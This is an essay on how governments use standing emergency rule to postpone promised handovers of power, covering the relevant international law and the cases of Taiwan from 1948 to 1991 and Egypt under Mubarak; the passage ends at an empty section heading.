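# Standing emergency rule as a way of postponing a promised handover of power

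## What emergency rule is and how it can delay a handover

A state of emergency is a legal condition, declared in response to a danger, that lets a government use powers or suspend rights when ordinary law would not. A committee of the International Law Association reported in 2025 that 166 of the 180 constitutions in one large database contained an emergency provision in 2021, and that 123 allowed some suspension of constitutional rights. Governments often use these provisions. From 1985, Leandro Despouy, a United Nations special rapporteur, kept a list of emergencies around the world. In *The Administration of Justice and the Human Rights of Detainees*, Despouy (1997) counted some 100 states and territories that had been under one during the previous twelve years.

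Many emergencies are short. One in the French Pacific territory of Wallis and Futuna lasted from 26 to 30 October 1986. But Colombia was under emergency rule for almost all of the period from 1945 to 1995, and Israel has been in a declared emergency since 1948.

The length of an emergency becomes a particular kind of political problem when the government has also promised a handover. A promised handover is a public or legal commitment to restore constitutional rule, hold elections or pass control to others, either at a stated date or once a stated condition is met. Governments in Taiwan, Egypt, Syria, Brunei, Myanmar and Ukraine have all kept emergency law in force while elections or constitutional limits were on hold. Their reasons ranged from a full-scale invasion to dangers that few people outside the government still saw.

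### Declaring, renewing and ending

Martial law is a form of emergency rule in which the military takes over some policing, courts or administration. Other names for emergency rule include state of siege, suspension of guarantees and special powers. Despouy groups all of these with any measure that restricts rights further than the law normally permits. This wide definition is useful because governments sometimes impose such restrictions without declaring an emergency, which lawyers call a de facto emergency. Russia, for example, fought the second Chechen war under its ordinary defence and anti-terrorism laws and never proclaimed an emergency.

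A termination condition is the event or finding that is supposed to end the emergency, such as the rebels' surrender or a minister's certification that order has returned. Renewal is a decision to extend an emergency beyond its time limit. Many constitutions set this limit through a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. If an emergency has a termination condition but no time limit, it needs no renewal and continues until someone with the authority announces that the condition has been met.

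An emergency becomes entrenched when it lasts so long that its powers become the normal way of governing. The Philippine government declared a state of emergency in 2016 after a terrorist attack in Mindanao, then used it to justify measures in its "war on drugs". Four years later it was still in force, and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights wrote that the exceptional state "appears to have become normalized".

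### What the Covenant permits

The main international standard is the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty whose parties undertake to respect rights such as free expression, fair trial and the vote. Article 4 allows derogation, a state's formal suspension of some of its human rights treaty duties during an emergency. A state may derogate only in a public emergency "which threatens the life of the nation", and only after officially proclaiming that emergency. Its measures may go no further than "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation", and they may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion. The state must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why. It must notify them again on the date the suspension ends.

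Even in an emergency, the Covenant does not let governments suspend certain rights, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The right to vote in "genuine periodic elections" (Article 25) is not on the list, which is probably the Covenant's most important omission for a study of postponed handovers. A government that postpones an election during a war or an epidemic does not break the Covenant merely by doing so, but it must show that the postponement was strictly necessary.

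The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a non-binding text on how to read the Covenant's exceptions, gives the fullest account of how serious the danger must be. The danger must be actual or imminent and affect the whole population and all or part of the territory. It must also threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulty alone does not qualify, and neither does "an apprehension of potential danger". A government therefore has a weak case if it relies on what its enemies might do some day.

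Article 4 sets no maximum length for an emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, partly filled this gap in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). It wrote that derogating measures must be "of an exceptional and temporary nature" and that the state's predominant objective must be a return to normality. It also read the requirement of strict necessity as a limit on duration as well as on territory and content. A measure that was lawful in the first month can therefore become unlawful in the tenth year, even if its wording is unchanged, because the danger has shrunk. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly about Türkiye's emergency after the failed coup of 2016, holding that the case for exceptional measures weakened as the threat declined.

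The UN Human Rights Committee also said that governments may not suspend a right "at will" just because it is missing from the protected list. A state that extends its emergency must send a new notice.

The Committee set no maximum number of months or years for an emergency. It can find that a state has broken the treaty and call for the measures to end, as it did with Uruguay's military government, but it cannot end them itself. Often it does not learn of them in time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the International Law Association, 107 states declared an emergency and only 31 notified a treaty body. The Committee had earlier recorded its regret at Egypt's failure to notify. On a strict reading, a state that fails to notify loses the right to derogate and stays bound by its ordinary duties, though in practice human rights courts and committees still make some allowance for the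 crisis.

The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* had 175 parties in March 2026, but Brunei and Myanmar have never joined, so it can serve only as a standard for judging their emergency rule. Syria acceded in 1969, six years into its emergency.

### The emergency as reason and as instrument

An emergency can hold up a handover in two ways that are easy to run together.

A government can give the emergency as its reason for delay. It accepts that it owes an election, or a return to the constitution, but says this must wait until the danger has passed. The Taliban authorities in Afghanistan used similar wording outside electoral politics in the 1990s, when they told women that they could go back to work and school only "when security conditions are restored". They did not withdraw the promise, but they set no date and would decide for themselves when the condition was met.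 The danger can be real, however. Several governments postponed elections during the pandemic, when crowded polling stations were a hazard. The International Law Association lists postponement among the common interferences with political participation, but insists that an interference may be lawful.

A government can also use emergency powers of detention, censorship and special courts against the people who would demand the handover. The introductory note to the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists' *Siracusa Principles* calls the unwarranted declaration of martial law or a state of emergency, very often under a pretext, one of the main instruments of repression. Despouy reports that, according to a later Chilean government, the country's military regime deprived some 200,000 people of their liberty between 1973 and 1980. At one stage Paraguay's state of siege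 applied only in the capital, Asunción, so the authorities arrested people in the provinces and moved them to the capital, where they could hold them for very long periods.

A government at war may postpone a vote without jailing its critics, while another may hold every vote on time with the likely winner in prison. El Salvador fits neither description neatly. President Nayib Bukele's government declared an emergency in 2022 and locked up more than 77,000 suspected gang members. The election of February 2024 went ahead, and Bukele won despite a constitutional ban on re-election. The crackdown's popularity helped him a good deal.

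When a government uses an emergency as both its reason for delaying a handover and its means of doing so, the two reinforce each other. The reason holds until somebody shows that the danger has passed, and emergency powers can silence the journalists, deputies and judges best placed to show it. Despouy went further and argued that a long emergency "degenerates into a factor of escalation of the crisis". If so, repression can cause the unrest that a government cites when it next renews the emergency. This is plausible, but Despouy was generalising from twelve years of monitoring and did not try to measure the effect.

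### Four questions

How long an emergency can delay a handover depends on what the government promised, who declares the emergency, who judges whether the danger persists, and what happens if nobody acts.

Some promises to hand over power are much easier to break quietly than others. Taiwan's government had a constitution already in force and overrode parts of it, so the handover required only removing obstacles, not designing a new system. In Egypt, the promise was to lift the emergency itself. Myanmar's military promised an election by a certain date. If a government misses a promised date, the public can see it, and the government has to explain itself or set another. But a promise tied to the end of a danger isn't overdue as long as the government can say the danger continues.

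Under most constitutions, the president or prime minister declares the emergency, and the legislature must often review the declaration within a fixed time. The review can restrain the executive only if the legislature is able to refuse. During the pandemic, Sudan's transitional government declared a health emergency that needed parliament's approval, but no parliament had yet been formed.

Deciding whether the danger persists is a separate power, and a government that holds it alone can prolong its own excuse for delay. Under the Siracusa Principles, the national authorities' judgment on whether measures are strictly necessary "cannot be accepted as conclusive". After army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967, the European Commission of Human Rights put the burden of proof on the new regime, examined the evidence and concluded that no public emergency had existed. The officers did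 not give way, and Greece, facing expulsion, left the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the Commission belonged. National courts tend to be more cautious. When Britain's highest court reviewed the detention of foreign terrorism suspects after the attacks of September 2001, it accepted that there was an emergency and rejected only the detention measure, as disproportionate. The International Law Association finds that judges generally rule against particular acts but seldom question the emergency itself. This usually leaves a government's reason for postponing a handover unchallenged, because that reason is the continued existence of the emergency.

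Deadlock, absence or neglect will end an emergency that lapses unless someone renews it, but will prolong one that continues until someone revokes it. In the second case, those who want the handover must assemble a majority, obtain a court ruling or mobilise a crowd. Even a renewal requirement offers limited protection if the legislature approves extensions routinely. In Paraguay under Alfredo Stroessner, whose rule began in 1954, parliament had to approve the state of siege every six months and routinely did so for decades.

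### The rival view

All four questions assume that the emergency itself helps rulers keep power. On a rival view, it is only a label for power they hold by other means, such as an army, a ruling party or a secret police, and they would have kept that power without it. Despouy comes near this view when he describes how eminent lawyers served the dictatorships of the 1970s by "clothing in legal apparel what was in fact nothing more than arbitrary rule".

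Some evidence suggests that a formal declaration of emergency can make little practical difference. In November 2014, Nigeria's House of Representatives refused to extend the emergency against the armed group Boko Haram, and the Senate stalled. The US State Department later reported that non-renewal had "little to no effect on day-to-day operations" in the three states concerned. Haiti's military rulers never proclaimed a state of siege after their 1991 coup, yet more than 1,000 people died in the following months.

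Some evidence, however, suggests that formally declaring an emergency does matter. In 1987 Nicaragua notified the UN that it was suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention, for security offences. It withdrew the notice, largely because the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had found such suspensions unlawful. Rulers also take the trouble to renew states of emergency on schedule, or to hold plebiscites to write emergency powers into a new constitution, as Ferdinand Marcos did in the Philippines and Augusto Pinochet did in Chile. They may only want respectability, but police officers, judges and civil servants may also obey more readily when an order has a legal basis, in which case the declaration itself gives rulers more power.

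The two views imply different outcomes when an emergency ends. If the emergency was only a label, lifting it should change little, and the handover should depend on something else, such as a lost war or a split in the army. If the emergency was helping to delay the handover, people should be freer to organise once it is lifted, and the government should lose its stated reason for delay.

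## Taiwan, 1948 to 1991: a constitution in force but suspended

### The three-stage promise

The Nationalist Party, or Kuomintang, promised to hand over power long before it governed Taiwan. Its founder, Sun Yat-sen, had led the revolution that made China a republic, and he blamed the republic's early failure on introducing parliamentary government too soon. Sun (1918), in *Selections from A Program of National Reconstruction*, proposed three stages instead. In the first, the revolutionary army would rule under martial law and sweep away the old order. In the second, "political tutelage", the party would teach people to govern themselves, beginning with the districts. Six years after the whole country became stable, the self-governing districts would send representatives to a National Assembly, which would adopt a constitution. After elections for president and Assembly, the revolutionary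 government would "hand over its governing power to the president", and the third stage, constitutional government, would begin.

Sun set tutelage at six years but gave no starting date. The six years would run from "the attainment of political stability throughout the country", and the party in power was the obvious judge of that. His successor, Chiang Kai-shek, unified China by 1928 and began the period of tutelage, but the Assembly was delayed repeatedly, mostly for good reasons. Taiwan Review's *New blood for parliament* (1972), an article in a government magazine, describes the delays. The party called the Assembly for November 1936, postponed it for a year because of inexperience and procedural problems, and gave it up when Japan invaded. In 1940 delegates could not reach the wartime capital, and in 1941 Japanese bombs destroyed the hall. In May 1946 the government postponed the Assembly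 again because of the Communist rebellion.

The Assembly finally met in November 1946 and adopted a constitution on 25 December. The Communists and the Democratic League had already pulled out, according to the law textbook *憲法成立之法理*. *The Constitution of the Republic of China* (1947) took effect a year after its adoption. It divided the government into five branches called yuan, including the Executive Yuan (the cabinet), the Legislative Yuan and the Control Yuan, which supervised officials. The National Assembly became a separate body that elected the president and could amend the constitution. Elections in 1947 and 1948 filled all the representative bodies, so the Nationalists had formally kept Sun's promise.

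### The Temporary Provisions

On 18 April 1948, with the civil war going badly, the Assembly began to override a constitution that was less than four months old. It attached the Temporary Provisions Effective During the Period of Communist Rebellion, which had the same force as the constitution and would last as long as the "period of mobilisation" against the Communists that the government had begun in July 1947.

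The constitution already gave the president some emergency powers. He could declare martial law with the legislature's approval. After a natural disaster, an epidemic or an economic upheaval, he could also issue emergency orders, but only while the legislature was in recess, and the legislature had to confirm them within a month. Chiang's advisers complained that none of this covered a civil war. Wang (2025), in *1948年《動員戡亂時期臨時條款》的醞釀與制定*, used diaries and archives to show that Chiang was already working on the Provisions before he asked the scholar Hu Shih to run for president in his place. Historians had long believed that party leaders offered Chiang the Provisions to persuade him to run. One draft in Chiang's handwriting would have let the president issue orders without following any legal procedure.

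His advisers talked him out of that. In the version that passed, the president could take emergency measures only with a cabinet resolution, and the Legislative Yuan could change or cancel them. The 1948 text also provided two ways to end the Provisions. The legislature could ask the president to declare the mobilisation period over, and the president had to call a special session of the Assembly by 25 December 1950, which would decide whether to extend or abolish the Provisions if the period was still running. Wang's account suggests the review date was more a bargain than a safeguard. Delegates who wanted to enlarge their own powers were holding up the vote, so Chiang promised them a later session to discuss amendments. He took the date one of them had proposed and added a year.

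The special session never met. By December 1950 the government had lost the mainland and moved to Taipei, and the Provisions did not specify what would happen if nobody held the review. The government treated them as still in force. According to Taiwan Review's *The Constitutional Way To Victory* (1966), only 1,463 of 2,961 delegates attended when the Assembly next met, in March 1954, which was too few to amend the constitution. They resolved that the Provisions, which had been due for a decision in 1950, would stand until annulled. With too few delegates to amend the Provisions, the Assembly presumably could not have repealed them either.

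Chiang's second term was due to end in 1960, and the constitution allowed only two. In February of that year the Council of Grand Justices, the constitutional court, solved the quorum problem by ruling that the Assembly's "total membership" meant only the delegates able to answer a summons. Taiwan Review's *Problems of Constitutional amendment* (1960) then explained that a temporary clause was better than amending the term limit itself because it would "end by itself when the national crisis is declared to be ended".

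In March the Assembly suspended the two-term limit for the mobilisation period. The new text, published in the presidential gazette (總統府公報, *動員戡亂時期臨時條款*, 1960), also dropped the expired review date and the legislature's right to ask for the period to end. From then on, only the president could declare the rebellion over, and until he did, he could keep standing for re-election. Chiang remained president until his death in 1975.

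Two further rounds of amendment widened these powers. In March 1966 the Assembly let the president create a body to decide major policy on mobilisation and administer war zones. He could also reorganise the central government and hold elections for vacant or additional seats in territory the government still held. The 1972 amendment put those additional seats on a regular electoral cycle. The National Assembly's *Temporary Provisions Effective During the Period of the Communist Rebellion* (1948), as amended in 1972, promised mainland elections for the other seats "one by one, as each area is recovered".

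The Provisions delayed the handover through the clauses that kept people in office. The emergency measures, which were the Provisions' original purpose, mattered rather little. Wang counts eleven uses of them in forty years, seven before the government moved to Taiwan. The other four dealt with a flood in 1959, the break in relations with the United States (two orders, in 1978 and 1979) and the death in 1988 of President Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son.

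### A parliament that could not expire

The constitution gave legislators three-year terms and members of the Control Yuan and National Assembly six-year terms. The first legislators' terms ran out on 7 May 1951. Almost all their voters were on the mainland, under Communist rule, so on three occasions the president consulted the Legislative Yuan and extended the terms by a year.

By January 1954 the third extension and the Control Yuan's terms were both about to expire. The cabinet asked the Council of Grand Justices whether members could stay on. In the Judicial Yuan's *J. Y. Interpretation No.31* (1954), the Council ruled that a "severe calamity" had made elections impossible in practice, and that the constitution's system of five branches would break down if two of them stopped work. The first members would therefore continue until successors "are elected, convene and are convoked in accordance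 with the laws". The Assembly did not need a ruling, because under the constitution its delegates served until the day the next Assembly met.

The ruling was sensible in 1954, since the alternative was to have no legislature. But it replaced annual renewal with an extension that would last until an election was held across China, which nobody in Taipei could bring about without winning the war. It set no date to review the question.

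Meanwhile the members aged. The advancing Communists had trapped some on the mainland, and the number who had reached Taiwan fell steadily as members died. The table combines the counts in Taiwan Review's 1972 article with average ages from a party reform paper of 1987–88. I took the ages from a second study by the same historian, Wang (王), in *國會「充實」與法統擬像*.

| Body | Original seats, 1947–48 | Members, July 1972 | Seats added in 1969 | Seats added in 1972–73 | Average age of senior members, about 1988 |
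|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Assembly | 2,961 | 1,392 | 15 | 53 | 77 |
| Legislative Yuan | 760 | 425 | 11 | 51 | 80 |
| Control Yuan | 180 | 65 | 2 | 15 | 82 |

The government held its first supplementary elections in December 1969, and about three million people voted. The winners joined the frozen parliament on the same terms as its existing members, because the 1972 amendment let everyone already in office stay until elections could be held across China. Only members elected from 1972 onwards had to stand for re-election. They were roughly one in nine members of the legislature, and the government selected 15 of the 51 new legislators from Chinese communities overseas instead of holding a vote.

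Those elections undercut the official reasoning. Voting was impossible on the mainland, but Taiwan had elected local and provincial assemblies for years. The obstacle was the government's claim to represent all of China. A parliament elected only on Taiwan would have seemed to represent only Taiwan, and the surviving members from provinces such as Hunan and Shandong were the closest thing the government had to mainland voters. In the 1970s and 1980s, party officials and senior delegates looked for ways to replace these members without giving up that claim. They considered having the president pick new "mainland" members, or letting people on Taiwan vote according to their family's home province. Critics questioned whether any association of emigrants could claim a mandate from the people of a mainland province.

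### What martial law did

Martial law was a separate measure. Chen Cheng, the governor of Taiwan, declared it on 19 May 1949, four weeks after Communist troops had taken Nanjing, the Nationalist capital. The *Taipei Times* history column *Taiwan in Time* reports that Chen feared Communist infiltrators among the retreating Nationalists and was probably also reacting to student protests. The decree's legality was doubtful because the constitution gave the power to declare martial law to the president, subject to the legislature's approval, and Chiang's nationwide declaration of December 1948 had excluded Taiwan. Chen later wrote that he had acted on orders from the central government. The decree lasted 38 years and 56 days.

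Chen's order closed all but three ports, set curfews and banned strikes, public gatherings and "spreading rumors". Later that month a new law on rebellion made death the automatic sentence for rebels and traitors and sent all such cases to military courts, even though the constitution barred those courts from trying civilians. According to *Martial Law*, a human rights account of the decree, the authorities later issued more than thirty regulations under it. They banned new political parties and newspapers, vetted films and set rules for schoolchildren's hair.

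The Provisions and Interpretation No. 31 delayed the handover by giving the incumbents legal grounds to stay in office, and martial law did so by stopping anyone else from organising to replace them.

No firm total exists for how many people the regime tried, imprisoned or killed. The Transitional Justice Commission, a state body that investigated the period, had compiled 13,268 political cases by February 2021 (Taipei Times 2021). By the end of that year it had identified 21,257 victims, according to *State Repression Framework Outlined* (2021), a summary from the International Center for Transitional Justice. The commission's database covers only cases that went to trial, according to Taiwan Today, so it omits anyone the authorities killed or held without a trial. Estimates of deaths vary more widely. Hsieh (2012), in *生死之間*, a thesis on death sentences, estimates that at least 800 people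 lost their lives. Shattuck (2019), in *Transitional Justice in Taiwan*, writes of "thousands" whom the party imprisoned, tortured and executed, without separating the three.

Chiang had the power to review military verdicts, and the Commission's data record him taking part in court procedures 4,101 times. He had intervened in 80 percent of the cases in which a military court replaced its first ruling with a harsher one. In *臺灣白色恐怖時期政治案件終審結果之解析*, the political scientist Su (蘇, 2021) analysed the Commission's database statistically and found that death sentences were more likely in cases Chiang had reviewed. Su also found that both death sentences and acquittals were more likely in the six months after the Korean War broke out in June 1950, so the war scare did not simply make every court harsher. The Commission found that a gradually more independent judiciary and a right to legal counsel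 made punishments less severe from the mid to late 1950s.

Some of the trials were bad even by the standards of the time. Decades later, the Control Yuan censured the defence ministry in its *糾正案文* over two investigations of alleged Communist bases. Villagers had testified that interrogators tortured them into false statements, and military judges had ignored defendants who protested that they could not read their own confessions. The state paid NT$116.9 million in compensation.

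### The government's case

In the 1950s the danger was real. Communist troops had landed on Kinmen, a Nationalist-held island just off the mainland coast, in October 1949, but Nationalist forces beat them back. Communist forces shelled Kinmen in 1954, captured the Yijiangshan islands in January 1955 and bombarded Kinmen again, far more heavily, in 1958. Beijing said openly that it meant to take Taiwan. A government in that position could have met most of the tests in the Siracusa Principles for at least some of its measures.

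Officials also argued that the Provisions protected the constitution. Chiang opposed any formal amendment until people on the mainland could take part in it, and the Provisions, as a temporary attachment, left the original text intact for them. Taiwan Review pointed out in 1966 that the legislature still controlled the budget, and it quoted Abraham Lincoln on a commander-in-chief's right to take any measure that might subdue the enemy. Chiang promised to give the powers back to the Assembly "once the Communist rebellion is suppressed."

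The weakness in this case was Chiang's condition for returning the powers. He promised to return them when the Communists had lost, not when Taiwan was safe or the shelling stopped, and by 1966 the Communists had governed the mainland for seventeen years. The argument for keeping him in office had a similar problem. An official article from around 1960, carried by Taiwan Today, calls his services "indispensable at this critical moment", but the emergency had not ended when he took a fourth term in 1966.

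Conditions on Taiwan also changed faster than the official argument for emergency rule. The population more than doubled between 1947 and 1966, to 13 million, and none of those people had voted in a general election for the national parliament since the 1940s. By 1987 the government's spokesman was arguing that emergency rule had affected daily life so little that some citizens did not know it was in force, which, if true, made it hard to see why the country still needed it.

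### Lifting martial law while the threat "has not diminished"

Chiang Ching-kuo, who became president in 1978, began to dismantle the system in 1986. He had a party committee study six political reforms. Some members objected even to discussing martial law and the ban on new parties, but he overruled them. The opposition was growing, the United States had transferred its recognition to Beijing, and the party needed a better justification for its rule than a war it was not fighting. Wang adds that Chiang saw reform as an asset in Taiwan's political contest with the Communists, the same rivalry that had been used to justify the emergency.

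Chiang Ching-kuo lifted martial law from midnight on 14 July 1987. In a statement printed in Taiwan Review's *Emergency Decree Lifted* (1987), the government said that the Communist threat "has not diminished" and that the country was still in the mobilisation period. The premier, Yu Kuo-hwa, said the government and people could now manage any crisis "in a democratic manner". For nearly four decades, the test for ending the emergency had been whether the enemy was still there, which Taiwan's government could not change. The test was now whether Taiwan could cope with the enemy by ordinary means, which the government could influence.

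A new National Security Act took over some of the old controls, covering travel in and out of the country, security searches and the coast. The NZPA-AFP report *Martial law lifted* mentioned critics who found the act too restrictive, and the government denied that it was a "repackaging" of martial law. The government had a fair point, since civilians would no longer face military courts and those already imprisoned by them would have their sentences commuted. It also promised laws allowing people to form parties and demonstrate. But the act's full title still referred to the mobilisation period, and the Provisions, the old parliament and the president's power to decide when that period ended all remained in place.

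### The end of the long parliament

Before the government could remove the old members, it had to decide what purpose they served. In 1982 Chiang Ching-kuo had told the National Assembly that the state's legitimacy came from the constitution, which implied that it did not come from the Assembly's elderly members. In November 1987 he ruled out special seats for mainlanders. He died two months later, and his successor, Lee Teng-hui, inherited a plan to add more elected seats and persuade the senior members to retire voluntarily.

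Many of them refused. Assembly delegates demanded seats for mainland representatives, and some talked of recalling Lee if he pressed on. They had leverage because the Assembly would choose the next president in 1990 and only it could repeal the Provisions. Lee spent much of 1989 reassuring them about mainland seats.

Voters added to the pressure for reform in December 1989, when the opposition Democratic Progressive Party took control of six counties in the first large elections since martial law ended. Commentators largely blamed the Nationalists' losses on the unreformed parliament, and in a newspaper poll that month about 80 percent of respondents wanted its old members to retire quickly. This is some evidence that martial law had practical effects, since the opposition could campaign legally and make the old parliament an election issue once it was lifted. The effect is hard to isolate,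 though, because the opposition had already been gaining strength before martial law ended in 1987.

On 21 March 1990 the Assembly elected Lee with 641 of 668 votes. Taiwan Review's *Dawn Of A New Era* (1990) acknowledged that members elected in 1947 still dominated it. That week students were occupying a square in central Taipei to demand that the Assembly be dissolved and the Provisions abolished. The next month the Legislative Yuan, while reviewing the budget, asked the Council of Grand Justices whether the first members could stay in office indefinitely.

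The Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 261*, issued on 21 June 1990, ruled that national representatives could not stay in office indefinitely without re-election. It called periodic elections "a sine qua non" of constitutional democracy and held that the 1954 ruling was never meant to abolish them. Members who had never faced re-election had to leave by 31 December 1991, and those who could not do the job or often failed to do it had to leave immediately. The government was to plan a new election, with some seats representing the whole country.

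The government had still not "recovered" the mainland in 1990, and the justices did not find that the calamity had ended. They treated the 1954 ruling as a response to its time and pointed out that the government had held regular elections on Taiwan since 1969. It is unclear how much the court achieved by itself, as is often the case when judges rule on an emergency. Wang cites the legal scholar 葉俊榮 (Yeh Jiunn-rong), who thinks the ruling differed little from what the government was already planning. But that plan had relied on voluntary retirement, and the ruling set a date for the members to leave.

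The Assembly, still full of first-term members, voted in April 1991 to abolish the Temporary Provisions. Lee declared the mobilisation period over as of 1 May, nearly four years after the end of martial law. In August the legislature removed the words "mobilisation period" from the title of the election law (總統府公報, *公職人員選舉罷免法*, 1991). Voters elected a new National Assembly that December and a new Legislative Yuan a year later.

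The Communist Party still governed in Beijing, claimed Taiwan and refused to rule out taking it by force. Chiang Kai-shek's condition for giving back his powers, the suppression of the rebellion, was never met, but his successors gave them back anyway.

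## Egypt, 1981 to 2012: an emergency renewed by parliament

Egypt's parliament had to vote every few years to keep the emergency in force, whereas Taiwan's Temporary Provisions lasted because nobody had to renew them. Parliament renewed the emergency every time under Hosni Mubarak, who was president from 1981 to 2011. For most of that time his government said only that the emergency would end when the danger did, but in 2005 Mubarak promised to replace it with a counterterrorism law. Parliament then renewed the emergency three more times, and Mubarak fell from power before any such law appeared.

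### What Law 162 allowed

The emergency rested on a law from 1958, when Egypt and Syria briefly formed a single state. The president could declare an emergency when war, the threat of war, internal disturbances, a disaster or an epidemic endangered security or public order, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's English translation of *Law No. (162) of the Year 1958 Concerning the State of Emergency* (1958). He had to state the reason, the area and the starting date, but not an end date. He also had the power to end the emergency.

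During an emergency the president could restrict meetings and movement by written or spoken order. He could detain anyone he suspected or thought dangerous, and order searches without following ordinary criminal procedure. He could censor letters and newspapers, close printing works and seize property. The law let him delegate these powers, and in practice the interior ministry issued the detention orders.

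State security courts tried people accused of breaking the president's orders. The president appointed the judges, could add army officers to the bench, and could send ordinary criminal cases to the same courts. Defendants had no right of appeal. A verdict became final only when the president ratified it, and he could reduce the sentence, cancel it or order a retrial. If the retrial ended in an acquittal, he had to accept it. When an emergency ended, these courts kept the cases already before them, which mattered in 2012 and again in 2021.

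The constitution gave parliament its role. In July 1993 Egypt's delegates told the UN Human Rights Committee that the executive could not proclaim an emergency on its own and that the latest three-year extension had required an act of parliament (*Summary Record of the 1244th Meeting*, 1994). They presented this as the first safeguard against abuse. They also said the emergency would end when the exceptional circumstances behind it ended.

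Egypt first used the law in June 1967, during the war with Israel, and kept the state of emergency in force until President Anwar Sadat lifted it in May 1980. Less than eighteen months later, on 6 October 1981, Islamist militants assassinated Sadat, and the government immediately reimposed the emergency. Sadat's vice-president, Mubarak, succeeded him.

### Detention orders and release orders

Amnesty International's *Security police detentions undermine the rule of law* (1992) describes how detainees could challenge their detention under the law. After 30 days (the 1958 law, in ICNL's translation, had required six months), a detainee could petition a state security court, which had 15 days to decide. If it ordered release, the interior minister could object, and the case went to a second court, whose release order was binding. Judges ordered release in most cases, because the ministry often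 justified a detention in a single sentence, but the process still took two to three months.

When a second court ordered a detainee's release, the security police got round the ruling by moving him to a police station for a few days, then returning him to prison under a new detention order. Ahmed Ibrahim al-Naggar, a 29-year-old chemist, had been in custody since February 1991 when a second court ordered his release that July. The police held him for ten days and issued a new order. The court then rejected his next petition because the new order was less than 30 days old, although he had been detained for more than five months.

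The practice had not changed much by the end of Mubarak's rule. Human Rights Watch (2010) described the case of Hany Nazeer, a blogger who had linked to a book that some of his neighbours thought insulting to Islam. The ministry had held him for 19 months under six successive detention orders, although courts had ordered his release five times. The novelist Mus'ad Abul Fagr was being held under his thirteenth detention order.

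The number of people held this way is uncertain. Egyptian defence lawyers and human rights groups estimated that about 5,000 people were in long-term detention without charge or trial in 2008 (Human Rights Watch, 2008), and at least 5,000 in 2010. Some had been there for more than a decade. These figures cover only people in custody at one time, and many more were detained over the years. Human Rights Watch reported tens of thousands of arbitrary arrests in 24 years of almost continuous emergency in *Egypt*, its review of 1991.

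Many of the detainees had nothing to do with violence. The authorities detained opponents of the Gulf War in 1991 and of the Iraq war in 2003, and according to Amnesty International they also made mass arrests before elections. The main target in later years was the Muslim Brotherhood, a banned Islamist movement whose members could still stand for election as independents. When a civilian court dismissed all charges against the Brotherhood's deputy leader, Khairat al-Shatir, and 15 colleagues, Mubarak transferred their cases to a military tribunal within days. In April 2008 the tribunal sentenced Shatir and 24 others to terms of up to ten years.

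### The renewals and the votes

By the late 1980s parliament was extending the emergency for three years at a time. In Despouy's UN list, one term ends in May 1991 and another begins on 1 June. Mubarak called the 1991 vote without telling legislators it would be on the agenda, cutting short a campaign against renewal. The government cited terrorism, assassinations and drug trafficking. The prime minister, Atef Sedki, added that after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait some countries wanted to "export their terrorist plots to Egypt". Critics suspected the government was more worried about protests over rising prices. Four opposition parties wrote to Mubarak that legislators had never meant the emergency law to become permanent.

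Further three-year terms followed, including one that parliament approved in May 2000, due to expire in May 2003. According to Human Rights Watch's *Egypt's Emergency without End* (2003), the government introduced a renewal bill without notice on 23 February 2003 and passed it the same day. One minister defended the bill by pointing to the police powers that the United States had adopted after September 2001. Opposition members replied that Egypt had seen no significant terrorist attack for more than three years.

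The later renewals were for two years each. The table gives the votes in the 454-seat People's Assembly. The figures come from Human Rights Watch for 2003, The Jerusalem Post's *Egypt parliament extends emergency laws by 2 yrs* for 2006 and the Los Angeles Times' *Egypt* (2008) for 2008. For 2010, Human Rights Watch counted 101 votes against, while *Parliament approves two-year emergency law extension* (2010), an agency report in Daily News Egypt, gave 103.

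| Vote | Length | For | Against | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2003 | 3 years | large majority | 30 | The war on terrorism |
| 30 April 2006 | 2 years | 287 | 91 | Terrorism, until a new law was ready |
| 26 May 2008 | 2 years | 305 | 103 | Terrorism, and the new law was not ready |
| 11 May 2010 | 2 years | 308 | 101 or 103 | Terrorism and drugs, until a new law was adopted |

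Votes against renewal more than tripled between 2003 and 2008, mostly because the Brotherhood had won a large bloc of seats. *Counter-terrorism against the background of an endless state of emergency* (2010), a report by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), put that bloc at 88 seats. The added opposition did not change the outcome, because Mubarak's National Democratic Party held more than two-thirds of the Assembly and could pass a renewal on the day it was introduced.

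The renewal votes seem to have been politically difficult for the government, because it took trouble over their timing. It gave no notice of the 1991 vote and held the 2003 vote three months early. The 2006 vote fell on the day before a public holiday, which CIPE, an American organisation that promotes democracy and private enterprise, saw as a way to reduce protests. The opposition lacked the votes to block renewal, but the expiry date gave it a day to organise around. Opposition members came to the 2006 session in sashes reading "No to the state of emergency", and the police had reportedly arrested 25 Brotherhood members the week before as they put up posters against renewal.

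### How real the danger was

The government had good reason to fear political violence, at least for part of this period. Gunmen killed the speaker of parliament, Rifaat al-Mahgoub, in October 1990, and others tried to kill three former interior ministers. Islamist groups fought an insurgency through much of the 1990s, and in November 1997 they killed 62 people, most of them foreign tourists, at a temple near Luxor. Bombers attacked resorts in Sinai in 2004 and 2005, and Dahab on 24 April 2006, six days before parliament voted on renewing the emergency. When Egypt defended its record at the UN in 2010, its delegation cited this history, from Sadat's assassination to attacks on foreigners, according to a document in UPR Info (2013).

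Amnesty accepted that the authorities had a duty to catch the people responsible, but objected that they also detained critics and suspected opponents without trial.

But the renewals did not follow the level of violence. Parliament approved a three-year extension in 1991, when the insurgency was about to worsen, and approved three years again in 2000 and 2003, after it had faded. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's reading of the Covenant, Egypt should have reduced the emergency powers or shortened the emergency as violence fell. Even Egypt's official National Council for Human Rights, headed by the former UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said on 20 May 2008 that "nothing any longer justifies the extension of the state of emergency" and that Egypt was enjoying "a period of stability", but parliament extended the emergency six days later.

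### The law that was supposed to replace it

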